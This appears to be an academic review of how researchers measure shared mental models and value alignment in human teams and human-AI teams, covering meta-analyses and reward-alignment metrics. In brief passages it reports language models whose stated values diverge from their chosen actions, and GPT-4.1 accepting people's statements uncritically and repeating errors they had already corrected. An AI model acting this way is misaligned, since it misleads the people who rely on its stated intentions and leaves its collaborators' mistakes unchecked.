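Psychologists designed most of these methods for people. With an AI system, researchers first have to decide what counts as its model. If a planning program has a written reward function and a table of probabilities, its designer can compare both with the person's answers. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have only a policy, with no separate list of beliefs. In that case, researchers can change one feature of the situation at a time, such as the wind, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

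A language model can fill in the same questionnaire as a person, which makes their answers easy to compare. But the model's answers may not reflect whatever determines its actions, so they are weak evidence of shared understanding. Hegemann and colleagues cite a test called ValueActionLens, which showed discrepancies between the values that language models state and the actions they select.

Who examines the system also matters. A designer may have access to the system's weights and stored data, but a human teammate usually has only its words and actions. The designer could find that the system and the teammate have the same priorities even though the teammate cannot predict what the system will do.

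### Following the work as it happens

In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) used a language model to track both teammates' mental models through their conversation. Twenty pairs of people played a video game in which they had to photograph certain targets from the same tower. One player, the Spotter, was given written descriptions of the targets but had a limited view. The other, the Photographer, had better binoculars but relied on the Spotter to know what to look for. Each pair played four eight-minute levels, including a mountain search and rescue.

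After each remark, the language model updated a record of each player's beliefs, goals and commitments. It then looked for four kinds of discrepancy:

- **Belief contradiction:** One player believes something and the other believes the opposite.
- **Omission:** One player's model lacks something that the other believes.
- **False belief:** A player's belief conflicts with the known facts.
- **Unsupported belief:** Neither the known facts nor the other player's model confirms or contradicts a belief.

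The model found 1,447 discrepancies, from 44 to 176 per pair. Most were omissions; false and unsupported beliefs were rare. A pair's average count over the first three levels correlated at 0.56 with its count on the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that this may only mean that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. As evidence that the counts matter, they compare two pairs. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 for identifying targets, and the other scored 5. Two pairs are far too few to show that discrepancies harm performance.

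The method doesn't interrupt people's work, and it shows what kind of gap a pair has. But it can detect only what people say or what their roles imply they should know. A pair that coordinates well with little talk, like the expert crews that inspired the theory, might appear to have many omissions. Also, some omissions are harmless, since a Photographer doesn't need every detail of the Spotter's instructions.

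In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked people to report on their own thinking instead. They recruited 25 pairs for the Map Task, in which a Guide describes a route by text message and a Follower draws it on a map that doesn't show it. In about half the sessions, the Guide could also watch the Follower draw. When the route was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, the participants briefly described the team's goal, their partner's intention and their own reasoning. Afterwards, they went back through screenshots of their own actions and labelled each one, 2,987 in total.

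For each action, participants chose from preset answers about how clear the team was on what to do, whether their partner seemed to understand, and what led to the action. They also marked whether they and their partner had a shared understanding. Anyone who answered "no" had to choose a reason, such as a different understanding of the goal, a different understanding of the current state, or missing information. Few other methods separate these causes.

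Labels that people add afterwards may be rationalisations. To check this, Chen and colleagues measured how similar participants' answers during the task were to explanations given later. The average similarity was 0.43 when the answer and explanation came from the same participant, and 0.33 when the explanation came from another participant at the same stage, so the later explanations contain something specific to the person. However, participants could see their nearest earlier answer while they labelled each action, which may have produced some of the similarity.

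The dataset also suggests that feelings of agreement may be an unreliable measure of shared understanding. Participants marked their partner as understanding and aligned on about 67% of actions when the Guide could see the drawing, compared with 52% when the Guide could not. Yet the finished routes were no more accurate, scoring an average of 0.65 when the Guide could see the drawing and 0.67 when the Guide could not. These figures are rough because they come from only 25 pairs.

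Chen and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict the labels from the history of a session, including earlier labels. Without extra training, four models correctly predicted what drove a Follower's next action 52% to 60% of the time, but only 23% to 32% of the time for a Guide's. Giving GPT-5.5 the correct labels improved its predictions of whether a Follower would write, draw or make a correction by only about two percentage points. A person's reasons may be more useful for predicting where she will draw than whether she will draw at all.

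None of these pairs included an AI system. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know that they share. In each puzzle, one partner, the Helper, could see a pattern of four pieces and had to tell the other, the Worker, how to build it from a set of 24. Half the participants were Helpers and half were Workers, and GPT-4.1 played the other role. In half the sessions, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress. Each pair solved a practice puzzle and then four more that reused the same pieces, so that they could develop shorthand.

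The benchmark measures shared understanding by whether the finished pattern is correct, how the pair refer to the pieces, and how often they clarify or repair a misunderstanding. Pairs built more correct patterns when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, but they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next. They used about as many words whether or not the Helper could see the progress, and made fewer clarifications and repairs when the Helper couldn't. Studies of human pairs had suggested instead that people who can't see each other's work would compensate by talking more.

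The transcripts help explain this. GPT-4.1 often accepted what people said without checking it, and sometimes repeated mistakes they had already corrected. In one case, a person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction for the same piece in the next puzzle. Some participants did adapt to GPT-4.1. Its code gave every piece a number, and they began to use these numbers after it mentioned them. Poelitz and colleagues note that this shared vocabulary doesn't prove that the two sides have common ground.

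Some studies count successful coordination as evidence of common ground, so that an AI system doesn't get credit for only sounding as if it understands. But when a Helper guides a Worker in building a pattern on a board that the Helper can see, the Helper may correct errors one at a time until the pattern is right, even if the Worker has understood very little. To distinguish this from real common ground, researchers need the record of repairs as well as the finished pattern.

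### Which methods capture priorities, beliefs and expected actions?

| Method | Priorities | Beliefs about the situation | Expected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity ratings and card sorts** | Poorly | How the task works in general, but not current facts | Rarely |
| **Concept maps** | Poorly | How the task works in general | Yes, if members arrange actions in order |
| **Freeze probes (SAGAT)** | No | Yes | Yes, if the questions cover a teammate's next move |
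| **Perceived shared mental model scale** | No | Only the impression of agreement | Only the impression of agreement |
| **Perceived value alignment scale** | Only the user's impression | Not separately | Only the user's reaction to what the system did |
| **Discrepancies in dialogue** | Goals that people state, but not their weights | Yes, if people state them or their roles imply them | Commitments that people state |
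| **ALMANAC labels** | Whether the goal was clear, but not its weight | What people thought their partner understood | Reasons for an action, but not predictions of the partner's |
| **Common-ground benchmark** | No, because the task sets the goal | Yes, through references and repairs | Actual actions, but not predictions |

Priorities are measured least well. Adding goals to a list of concepts to be rated would not help much. Two searchers could both rate the pair "finding the hikers" and "keeping the drone safe" −4, because they agree that the goals conflict, and still disagree about which should come first.

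It would be better to fix the beliefs in advance and ask about a trade-off, such as how much extra risk to the drone a searcher would accept for a 10-point rise in the chance of finding someone. If she weights finding people at 0.7 and the drone's return at 0.3, the rise is worth 0.07, so she should accept a fall of up to 0.07/0.3, or about 23 points, in the drone's chance of returning. A researcher with access to the AI system's reward function can calculate the same figure for the system and compare the two. Some experiments with AI agents come close to this by having people rank features and demonstrate their best route.

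Expected actions are easier to measure, but few of these methods measure them directly. A researcher could pause the search, ask the person where the drone will go next, and have the AI system predict where the person will go. The researcher could then resume the search and check both predictions against where the drone and the person go.

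## Do human teams that understand alike perform better?

Teams whose members have similar mental models perform better on average. Across studies that measured both similarity and performance, similarity accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in performance between teams. This is a weaker link than some summaries suggest, such as the National Academies report, which says that shared mental models "often strongly affect performance".

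### Pairs in a flight simulator

Much of the later research follows the pattern of *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*. In that experiment, 56 pairs of undergraduates rated the similarity of concepts about the task and the team, and a network-based algorithm compared the partners' ratings.

Mathieu and colleagues found that pairs with more similar mental models of either the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. When they controlled for team process, or how well the pairs worked together, similarity was no longer significantly linked to performance. This pattern, called full mediation, fits the theory that similar models help partners coordinate and that coordination improves performance.

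However, the experiment could have missed a modest direct link, because with 56 pairs a simple correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant. A 2005 study by largely the same group had more mixed results, as described in Lim and Klein's (2006) *Team mental models and team performance*. Similar task models again went with better process and performance, but similar teamwork models did not.

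### Soldiers and air traffic controllers

Lim and Klein tested the idea outside the laboratory, with 71 combat teams of seven or eight soldiers in the Singapore Army. The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random, so the most capable could not choose to serve together. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each member rated how closely each pair of 14 statements about procedures, tasks and equipment was related, 91 pairs in all. Members did the same for 14 statements about teamwork, such as "Team members trust each other". Three army captains rated the same pairs, and Lim and Klein measured accuracy against the average of the captains' models.

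Three weeks later, each team spent a day on a combat circuit in the jungle, where its tasks included securing a road junction, laying an ambush and evacuating the injured. Trained assessors rated how efficiently and how well the team carried out each task. The table shows how strongly the earlier measures correlated with these ratings.

| | Similarity between teammates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Taskwork models** | 0.29 | 0.42 |
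| **Teamwork models** | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The evidence is stronger for taskwork models than for teamwork models. The two teamwork correlations are significant on a one-sided test, which can detect only a positive link, but fall just short of significance on the usual two-sided test. After allowing for differences between the three battalions, similarity and accuracy together explained another 19% of the variance in performance for taskwork models and 10% for teamwork models.

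None of these teams thought much alike. On average, two teammates shared only about 20% of the links in their networks, whereas the captains' taskwork models had an average similarity of 0.71. The study therefore compares teams that shared little with teams that shared slightly more, and it can't show how well a team would do if its members had nearly identical models.

Smith-Jentsch and colleagues (2005) studied air traffic controllers. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) reports that their study examined how controllers thought people in different positions depended on each other to reach their goals, and that it used objective measures of performance. Lim and Klein list it among the studies in which shared models helped.

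### Combining the studies

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also published the review of measurement methods described earlier, which combines 23 studies of 1,511 teams. They averaged the correlations, giving more weight to larger studies, and then corrected for measurement error. In its simplest form, the correction is:

ρ = r / √(r₁·r₂)

- **r** is the correlation that researchers observed.
- **r₁** and **r₂** are the reliabilities of the two measures. A measure with no random error has a reliability of 1.
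- **ρ** is an estimate of the correlation that perfectly reliable measures would give.

The correction raised the average correlation between similarity and performance from 0.29 to 0.33. The table gives the corrected figures, with the number of studies in brackets.

| How researchers scored similarity | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| **All methods** | 0.22 (17) | 0.33 (19) |
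| **Within-group agreement** | −0.06 (5) | 0.39 (3) |
| **Concept-map scoring** | One study only | 0.35 (4) |
| **Pathfinder** | 0.30 (2) | 0.31 (5) |
| **Euclidean distance** | One study only | 0.31 (3) |
| **Consistency of members' ratings** | 0.20 (4) | 0.16 (6) |

Shared understanding is positively linked with performance under every method of measurement, but its link with process depends on the method. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that coordination depends on how members organise their knowledge, which questionnaires don't capture, while performance also depends on what they know. That may be right, but the Pathfinder figure for process comes from only two studies with a total of 106 teams, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods.

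The correlation with process also varies widely across settings. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that the middle 80% of true correlations run from −0.06 to 0.50 for process, compared with 0.22 to 0.44 for performance. In some settings, teams with similar mental models may work together no better than other teams.

Their larger review covers 65 studies and adds research on accuracy and on "transactive memory", or knowing which teammate knows what. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) and *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) are later reviews that began with those 65 studies and added newer ones.

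| Review | What it measures | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 23 studies | Similarity | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 65 studies | Similarity | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 65 studies | Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues | Similarity or accuracy | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Niler and colleagues | Similarity, accuracy or transactive memory | Not covered | 0.35 |

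The later reviews reach largely similar conclusions, but they share so many studies that they are not independent confirmations. One finding reversed between 2010, when transactive memory predicted performance better than similar or accurate models did (0.44 against 0.32), and 2017, when it predicted performance less well (0.29 against 0.39). Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and dispersed, and so need a common understanding more. Comparisons of this kind may also just be unstable.

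Niler and colleagues expected team cognition, their term for all of these measures, to matter more when a team has no other way to stay coordinated. As expected, its correlation with performance was 0.35 in teams that largely managed themselves and 0.28 in teams with a clear leader, who can settle disagreements whether or not the members think alike. They also predicted a stronger correlation in teams whose members worked at different times, but it was weaker there (0.22, from only six studies) than in teams that worked at the same time (0.36).

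### How much a correlation of 0.33 tells you

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share. This is about 11% for a correlation of 0.33 and about 5% for 0.22, the lower estimate for process.

These correlations can also be converted into the chance that a team with above-average similarity has above-average performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. A correlation of zero gives 50%, 0.33 gives 61%, and 0.22 gives 57%. At 0.22, about 43 of every 100 teams whose members think more alike than average would still work together worse than average.

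Odds of 61% might still be worth having for an army that trains hundreds of teams, provided that similarity actually causes the better performance.

### Does good teamwork produce shared models?

Teammates who plan together and keep each other informed will probably learn how the others think. Similar mental models may therefore be a result of good teamwork rather than its cause. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus accept that each influences the other, and quote the psychologists Kozlowski and Ilgen: "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process."

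The order of measurement slightly supports the idea that similar mental models improve performance. Mathieu and colleagues related similarity to later teamwork and performance, and Lim and Klein measured models three weeks before the combat circuit. But the soldiers in Lim and Klein's study had already trained together for ten weeks. A team that worked well from the start could have developed similar models by the tenth week and scored well in the thirteenth, even if the models contributed nothing.

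Niler and colleagues found that the link between shared models and performance did not grow steadily as teams spent longer together. The correlation was 0.31 for teams that had existed for hours, 0.30 for weeks, 0.38 for months and 0.30 for years. The last group would include teams like Smith-Jentsch's controllers, who had worked together for more than five years on average. One might expect a steady rise if shared models were only a by-product of good teamwork, but its absence is weak evidence against that explanation, because even a team that meets for one afternoon has some time to practise, and the figures include transactive memory.

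In the larger 2010 review, the correlation between similar or accurate mental models and performance was almost the same in experiments (0.31) as in other studies (0.32). But random assignment only shows the effect of whatever the researchers assigned. If they give half the teams cross-training, in which members learn each other's jobs, the training may improve the members' models, skills and teamwork all at once, so a correlation between models and performance still doesn't isolate the effect of the models.

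A better experiment would vary only how similarly teammates understand the task. Researchers could develop two equally good search procedures, then teach both members of some teams the same procedure and the members of other teams different ones. Hammond's experiments on conflict also trained partners separately, but he used cues that were not equally useful, and he was studying disagreement.

Subjective ratings of performance may also exaggerate the link. In the larger 2010 review, similarity correlated at 0.37 with subjective ratings but at 0.25 with objective measures, such as the number of targets destroyed. People who see a team working smoothly may score it generously. But objective results depend partly on things outside the team's control, which would weaken the correlation.

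### Sharing a wrong model

Similar models can also be wrong. Lim and Klein point out that a team whose members agree on the wrong priorities may work smoothly towards secondary goals. If so, similarity should help most when the shared model is accurate.

The evidence is mixed. Lim and Klein cite one study from 2000 in which teams with more accurate models performed better, and another from the same year that found no significant link. In the 2005 study by Mathieu and colleagues, the quality of a team's models did not by itself predict performance, but teams that shared high-quality models of teamwork performed best. Among the Singaporean soldiers, teams with more similar models performed better, as did teams with more accurate models, but the link between similarity and performance was no stronger in teams with accurate models than in other teams.

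That last result offers limited reassurance, because combined effects are hard to detect with 71 teams. Also, the similarity and accuracy of taskwork models correlated at 0.57, which means few teams can have had models that were both widely shared and badly wrong, as a test of the objection would require.

Similar models also tend to be accurate, so some of the apparent benefit of similarity may come from accuracy, though probably not all of it. When Lim and Klein analysed the similarity and accuracy of taskwork models together, similarity was still associated with performance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.32, compared with 0.19 for accuracy.

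### Performing better without coordinating better

If similar models improved performance only through team process, as in the flight simulator, the correlation between similarity and performance would equal the correlation between similarity and process multiplied by the correlation between process and performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus report 0.22 for the first and cite an estimate of 0.31 for the second. The product is 0.07, far below the 0.33 they found between similarity and performance. Replacing 0.22 with the Pathfinder figure of 0.30 raises the product only to 0.09. Most of the link between similarity and performance seems to come from something other than team process, at least as researchers have measured it.

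Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found similar results. Team process and cohesion (members' attachment to the team) together explained 12% of the variance in performance. Adding team cognition, including transactive memory, raised this to 17%.

The larger 2010 review also compares types of team. The figures below are for similar or accurate models.

| | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
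|---|---|---|
| **Action teams**, such as combat and sports teams | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| **Decision-making teams**, such as management teams | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| **Teams whose members depend highly on each other** | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| **Teams whose members depend moderately on each other** | 0.21 | 0.38 |

In the table, the link between similar models and performance is strongest in teams whose members depend on each other least. If similar models helped mainly by improving coordination, the link should be strongest where members depend on each other most. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that in less interdependent teams, the models may improve each member's own work. For example, two searchers who both read terrain well will have similar models of it, and each will search their own area better, even if they never coordinate.

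The original theory could still be right. It was meant to explain crews that coordinate with little talk, which an observer rating how well teammates communicate could easily miss. Two students flying a mission together may also have had few ways to score well without coordinating, which would explain why process accounted for the whole link. To test these explanations, researchers would have to measure whether teammates' actions fit together, as well as how well they seem to plan and communicate.

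These studies also do not show whether the more successful teams agreed on priorities, which similarity ratings capture poorly. Lim and Klein think that teams with similar mental models are likely to agree on priorities, but they did not test this.

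## Are agreement on priorities and agreement on action separate quantities?

Agreement on priorities and agreement on action are separate in principle, since two teammates can weight their goals differently and still choose the same route. It is harder to show how separate they are when people work with AI agents. Most studies of human teams can't show this because they don't measure priorities. A direct test has to measure both kinds of agreement in the same people and check whether those who score well on one also score well on the other.

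*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) is the most direct test so far. Sanneman and Shah tested four metrics of "reward alignment", the similarity between a person's reward function and an agent's, in an experiment with human participants. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports that the analysis pointed to two components, feature alignment (similar features and weights) and policy alignment (similar behaviour).

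### Four questions about an agent's priorities

An early version of the metrics appears in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021). A person learns something about an agent's reward function and then answers four kinds of question:

- **Free response:** She describes in her own words what the agent takes into account and how much each factor matters.
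- **Feature sub-selection:** She picks the relevant features from a list that also contains irrelevant ones, and gives them weights.
- **Preference elicitation:** She sees several trajectories, such as routes, and picks the one that is best by the agent's reward function.
- **Best demonstration:** She does the task herself in the way she thinks the agent's reward function favours.

The score for free response and feature sub-selection is the number of items the person and the agent share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. An item is either a feature or a comparison between two features. Suppose the agent cares about finding people, the drone's safety, and speed, in that order. It has three features and three comparisons, or six items. A person who leaves out speed but gets the rest right has two features and one comparison, all of which the agent shares, so she scores 3/6,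 or 0.5.

The score for preference elicitation is the proportion of correct answers. The score for best demonstration compares the value of the person's trajectory with the value of the best available trajectory.

### Scoring the drone's routes

Both of the metrics that Sanneman and her colleagues used in later work start from a reward function that is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = ω·Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the list of features of a state s, and ω is the list of weights. The feature ranking score, FR, ignores the size of the weights and compares only their order:

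FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

- **W_GT** is the set of pairwise comparisons between the true weights, such as "finding people matters more than the drone".
- **W_H** is the same set for the other party.

This score is stricter than the share of comparisons on which two parties agree. If they rank three goals and differ only in the order of the last two, they agree on two comparisons out of three. But their two sets together contain four different comparisons, because the opposite orderings of the last two goals count separately, so FR is 2/4, or 0.5.

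The best demonstration score, BD, is 1 minus the normalised regret, or how much value the other party's choice loses as a share of the most it could lose:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ⁻))

- **ξ\*** is the best trajectory by the true reward function.
- **ξ_H** is the trajectory that the other party chooses.
- **ξ⁻** is the worst trajectory.

Suppose the person directing the search weights finding people at 0.7 and the drone's safety at 0.3, and these are taken as the true weights. The AI system weights them at 0.55 and 0.45. Both predict the same outcome for each route.

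| Route | Finding people | Drone's safety | Person's score | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| **Y** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| **Z** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Both put finding people first, so FR is 1. But the person chooses X and the AI system chooses Y. By the person's weights, Y loses 0.06 out of a possible 0.46, so BD is 1 − 0.06/0.46, or 0.87.

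X and Y tie when the weight on finding people is 0.625, so any weight between 0.5 and 0.625 gives the same ranking of goals as the person's but a different route.

Suppose the AI system's weights are reversed to 0.3 and 0.7, and a new route W scores 0.9 for finding people and 0.8 for the drone's safety. W beats every other route on both features, so both teammates choose it whatever their weights. FR is then 0 and BD is 1.

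The best demonstration score also depends on which bad options are available. If Z were not an option in the first example, Y would be the worst route and the AI system would score 0 for the same choice. A score of 0.87 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else the drone could have done. The 2021 version of the formula divides by the value of the best trajectory alone and would give 0.90.

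Another weakness of feature ranking is that somebody has to supply the list of features. The person might also care about not frightening the hikers, and a ranking of only two goals would miss this. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), which develops tests of whether an agent is aligned with a person's reward function, similarly assumes that the reward function is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. The paper calls this its biggest assumption.

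### What happens when explanations become less faithful

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used both scores to test how well people understood a reward function from a simplified explanation. In one task, participants planned a path across a five-by-five grid in which each square was worth between −1 and 1. The values fell steadily with distance from the best square in one version of the grid and were random in the other.

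Participants saw a heat map that merged the squares into at most eight regions. Some maps grouped squares of similar value. Others grouped them by something irrelevant, such as how far left they were, so two equally detailed maps could differ in accuracy. Sanneman and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, which they call distortion, as the average squared error in predicting the true values from the map. After seeing a map, participants ranked a set of features by importance and drew the best path they could.

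In a second task, a colour's value depended on how much blue it contained, either smoothly or in steps. Participants saw a heat map of a colour chart, then planned a path through a separate grid of coloured samples. Each task had 45 participants after exclusions. The table gives the rank correlation between distortion and each score.

| Task | Feature ranking | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| **Grid, random values** | −0.83 | −0.68 |
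| **Grid, smoothly varying values** | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| **Colours, smoothly varying values** | −0.47 | Weak, not significant |
| **Colours, values in steps** | −0.40 | Weak, not significant |

In the grid task, both scores fell as the maps became less faithful, but in the colour task only the feature ranking score clearly fell. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this is because some participants guessed the best path even with an uninformative map, and because participants had to apply what they had learned from the colour chart to another grid, whereas the grid task showed the heat map on the grid itself.

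Lucky guesses add noise to the demonstration score, which can hide its relationship to other measures. The extra step, however, can create a real gap between priorities and action, because someone can know what matters and still fail to turn it into a plan. The results don't show which reason was more important. When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two versions of the colour task, the estimated effect of distortion on best demonstration was still negative (p = 0.12), so there may be a link that the task was too noisy to detect.

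The participants were also working out an agent's priorities, not acting on priorities of their own. A participant could score 1 on both metrics and still strongly disagree with the agent's priorities. The experiment therefore supports a distinction between knowing what an agent values and knowing what it would do. Teammates with their own views of what matters might show a different pattern.

### Two kinds of agreement or two kinds of question?

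The two components in the 2023 factor analysis might come from how the researchers asked their questions. People who are good at describing and ranking things may score well on both feature metrics, and people who are good at planning paths may score well on both policy metrics. The scores would then fall into the same two groups even if there were only one kind of agreement.

This objection applies directly to the 2021 metrics. Before collecting any data, Sanneman and Shah divided the metrics into "feature space" and "policy space" according to what each question asked about. They measured priorities only with questions about features and weights, and action only by asking people to judge or produce behaviour, so no analysis of the scores alone can separate the kind of agreement from the kind of question.

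Four metrics are also very few for a factor analysis. If each supplies one score, there are only six correlations between them, while an exploratory model with two factors effectively has seven free loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. Such a model could fit almost any six correlations, so a good fit would be weak evidence for two factors. Sanneman and colleagues also report that the policy metrics had weaker loadings than the feature metrics, which they attribute to the difficulty of turning a reward function into a good plan.

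The value alignment questionnaire by Hegemann and colleagues has a similar problem. Its statements form two groups, one on whether a system understands the user's values and one on whether it acts on them. This split may not be independent support for the distinction, because all eight statements about understanding are positive ("can put itself in my shoes") and all five about action are negative ("led me away from what I wanted"). People who tend to agree with whatever they read would produce two groups for that reason alone. One positive statement, about whether the user can influence the system's decisions, did join the action group at first, but its loading was only 0.27 in a second sample, and Hegemann and colleagues dropped it.

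The number of groups, or factors, was also partly a matter of judgement. One standard rule suggested six factors and another suggested eight, but Hegemann and colleagues kept two because a plot of the factors' strength levelled off after the second. They had defined value alignment in terms of values, goals and preferences, but the analysis did not reproduce those three levels.

Wording cannot fully explain the results of that study. Hegemann and colleagues randomly assigned people to a careful or a risky self-driving car, so both groups should have had much the same answering habits. Yet the careful car outscored the risky one by much more on action than on understanding. A system's behavior affects scores on the two sets of statements differently, even if wording exaggerates the gap between them.

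### Comparing weights without asking anyone

Simulations avoid the objection because they contain no questions. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) studied a car-like robot moving among people, a driving simulator, and a robot arm that serves drinks. For each, they generated 100 random sets of weights and treated some as a user's true weights and all as a robot's possible estimates. They compared how similar the true and estimated weights were, measured by the angle between them, with how good the robot's best path under the estimated weights was when judged by the true weights.

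The average correlation between agreement on priorities and agreement on action was 0.41 for the car-like robot and 0.45 for each of the other robots, but it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 for individual users and problems. In some problems, almost any reasonable weights led to a near-perfect path, while in others, weights with a similarity of about 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match) led to very poor paths.

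This happens because the best path does not change smoothly with the weights. A robot planning a path around an obstacle may pass on the same side for a wide range of weights, then suddenly switch to the other. The drone's path also switches suddenly when the weight on finding people falls below 0.625.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that unless two sets of weights match perfectly, there is no limit to how much value the robot's choice can lose, however similar the weights are. The drone example shows why. The person's weights and the AI system's have a similarity of 0.96, and choosing Y instead of X loses 0.06 in value. If every route's scores were ten times as large, the similarity would still be 0.96, but the loss would be 0.6. With scores a thousand times the original, the loss would be 60.

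Good behaviour in one problem also doesn't reliably predict good behaviour in another. In one of their examples, a user gives equal weight to a short path and a smooth one. One estimate puts the weights at 0.4 and 0.6 and another at 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally close to the truth. On the first trip, the 0.4 estimate loses 0.08 and the 0.6 estimate loses 0.52. With a different destination, the 0.4 estimate loses 0.17 and the 0.6 estimate loses nothing. Across the simulations, the quality of a robot's path in one problem correlated with its quality in another at 0.44 for the car-like robot, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks.

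So the similarity of weights and the quality of choices are different quantities, at least for planners that always optimise perfectly. They are still related, since the average correlations are clearly positive. The simulations do not show how much the two diverge when the weights belong to people and agents, since those weights are unlikely to be random. They also do not show that this difference produced the two components in Sanneman and Shah's experiment.

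Some definitions of alignment cover agreement on priorities but leave out agreement on action. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, finds that definitions are diverse and often shallow, and that some authors focus on coordinating objective functions. An agent could have an objective function very close to a person's and still choose badly.

### Ranking whole trajectories

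Feature ranking and best demonstration both need a known reward function to serve as the standard. A person's reward function is usually unknown. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a metric that needs only a person's preferences between trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares these preferences with the order in which a reward function puts the same trajectories:

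σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- **P** is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order.
- **Q** is the number that they put in opposite orders.
- **X₀** is the number of pairs that only the reward function treats as tied.
- **Y₀** is the number that only the person treats as tied.

The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. In the drone example, the person ranks the routes X, Y, Z and the AI system ranks them Y, X, Z. They agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

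| AI system's weights | Routes | Feature ranking | Best demonstration | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.55 and 0.45** | X, Y, Z | 1 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| **0.55 and 0.45** | W, X, Y, Z | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **0.3 and 0.7** | W, X, Y, Z | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Adding W improves both scores that depend on routes, although nobody's priorities have changed. With W available, reversing the weights changes only the feature ranking score. The coefficient can still reveal a difference that best demonstration misses, because it is below 1 even when both teammates choose W. They would disagree if bad weather closed that route. Muslimani and colleagues designed the coefficient partly to distinguish reward functions that favour the same best behaviour but rank other behaviour differently.

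The coefficient can also compare rankings of gambles, which show how much more one goal matters than another. One of their examples is a reward function that gives a self-driving car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked. Someone who would never take that risk still ranks a safe trip best and a crash worst, as the reward function does. Her ranking of the four options differs only in placing staying parked above the risky trip. That is one pair out of six, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

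Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work on reinforcement learning. Participants had to choose reward functions that matched an expert's preferences in a simple simulated world. When they could see the coefficient, they were 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that led to good behaviour.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task. They watched up to 15 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander, with an expert's preferred clip marked in each pair, and tried to find eight weights that matched the expert's preferences. All of them could see how many points their weights gave each clip, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on the finished weights touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and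 20% of the time otherwise.

The groups were tiny and the results varied a lot within each, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But the study shows that getting from actions to priorities is hard too. Participants knew which landings the expert preferred, yet they adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average.

### How to tell the explanations apart

To answer the objection about question formats, researchers would need to measure each kind of agreement with both kinds of question.

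| | Rank or describe | Choose or act |
|---|---|---|
| **Priorities** | Rank the goals | Choose between outcomes, from which researchers infer the weights |
| **Action** | Rank the routes | Fly a route |

If agreement on priorities and agreement on action are separate, people's scores should group by row, meaning by kind of agreement. Someone who matches the agent when ranking goals should also match it when researchers infer from her choices how much weight she gives each goal. If the scores group by column instead, the two components probably reflect how people answered.

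This design is unusual in measuring priorities through choices, but a method for doing so already exists. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) examines which responses people and language models prefer and calculates how strongly each factor, such as formality, influences those preferences, so no one has to say what matters to them. It then ranks the factors for each side and compares the rankings. In a team, researchers would also need to state the result of each option, so that members could not hold different beliefs about the results.

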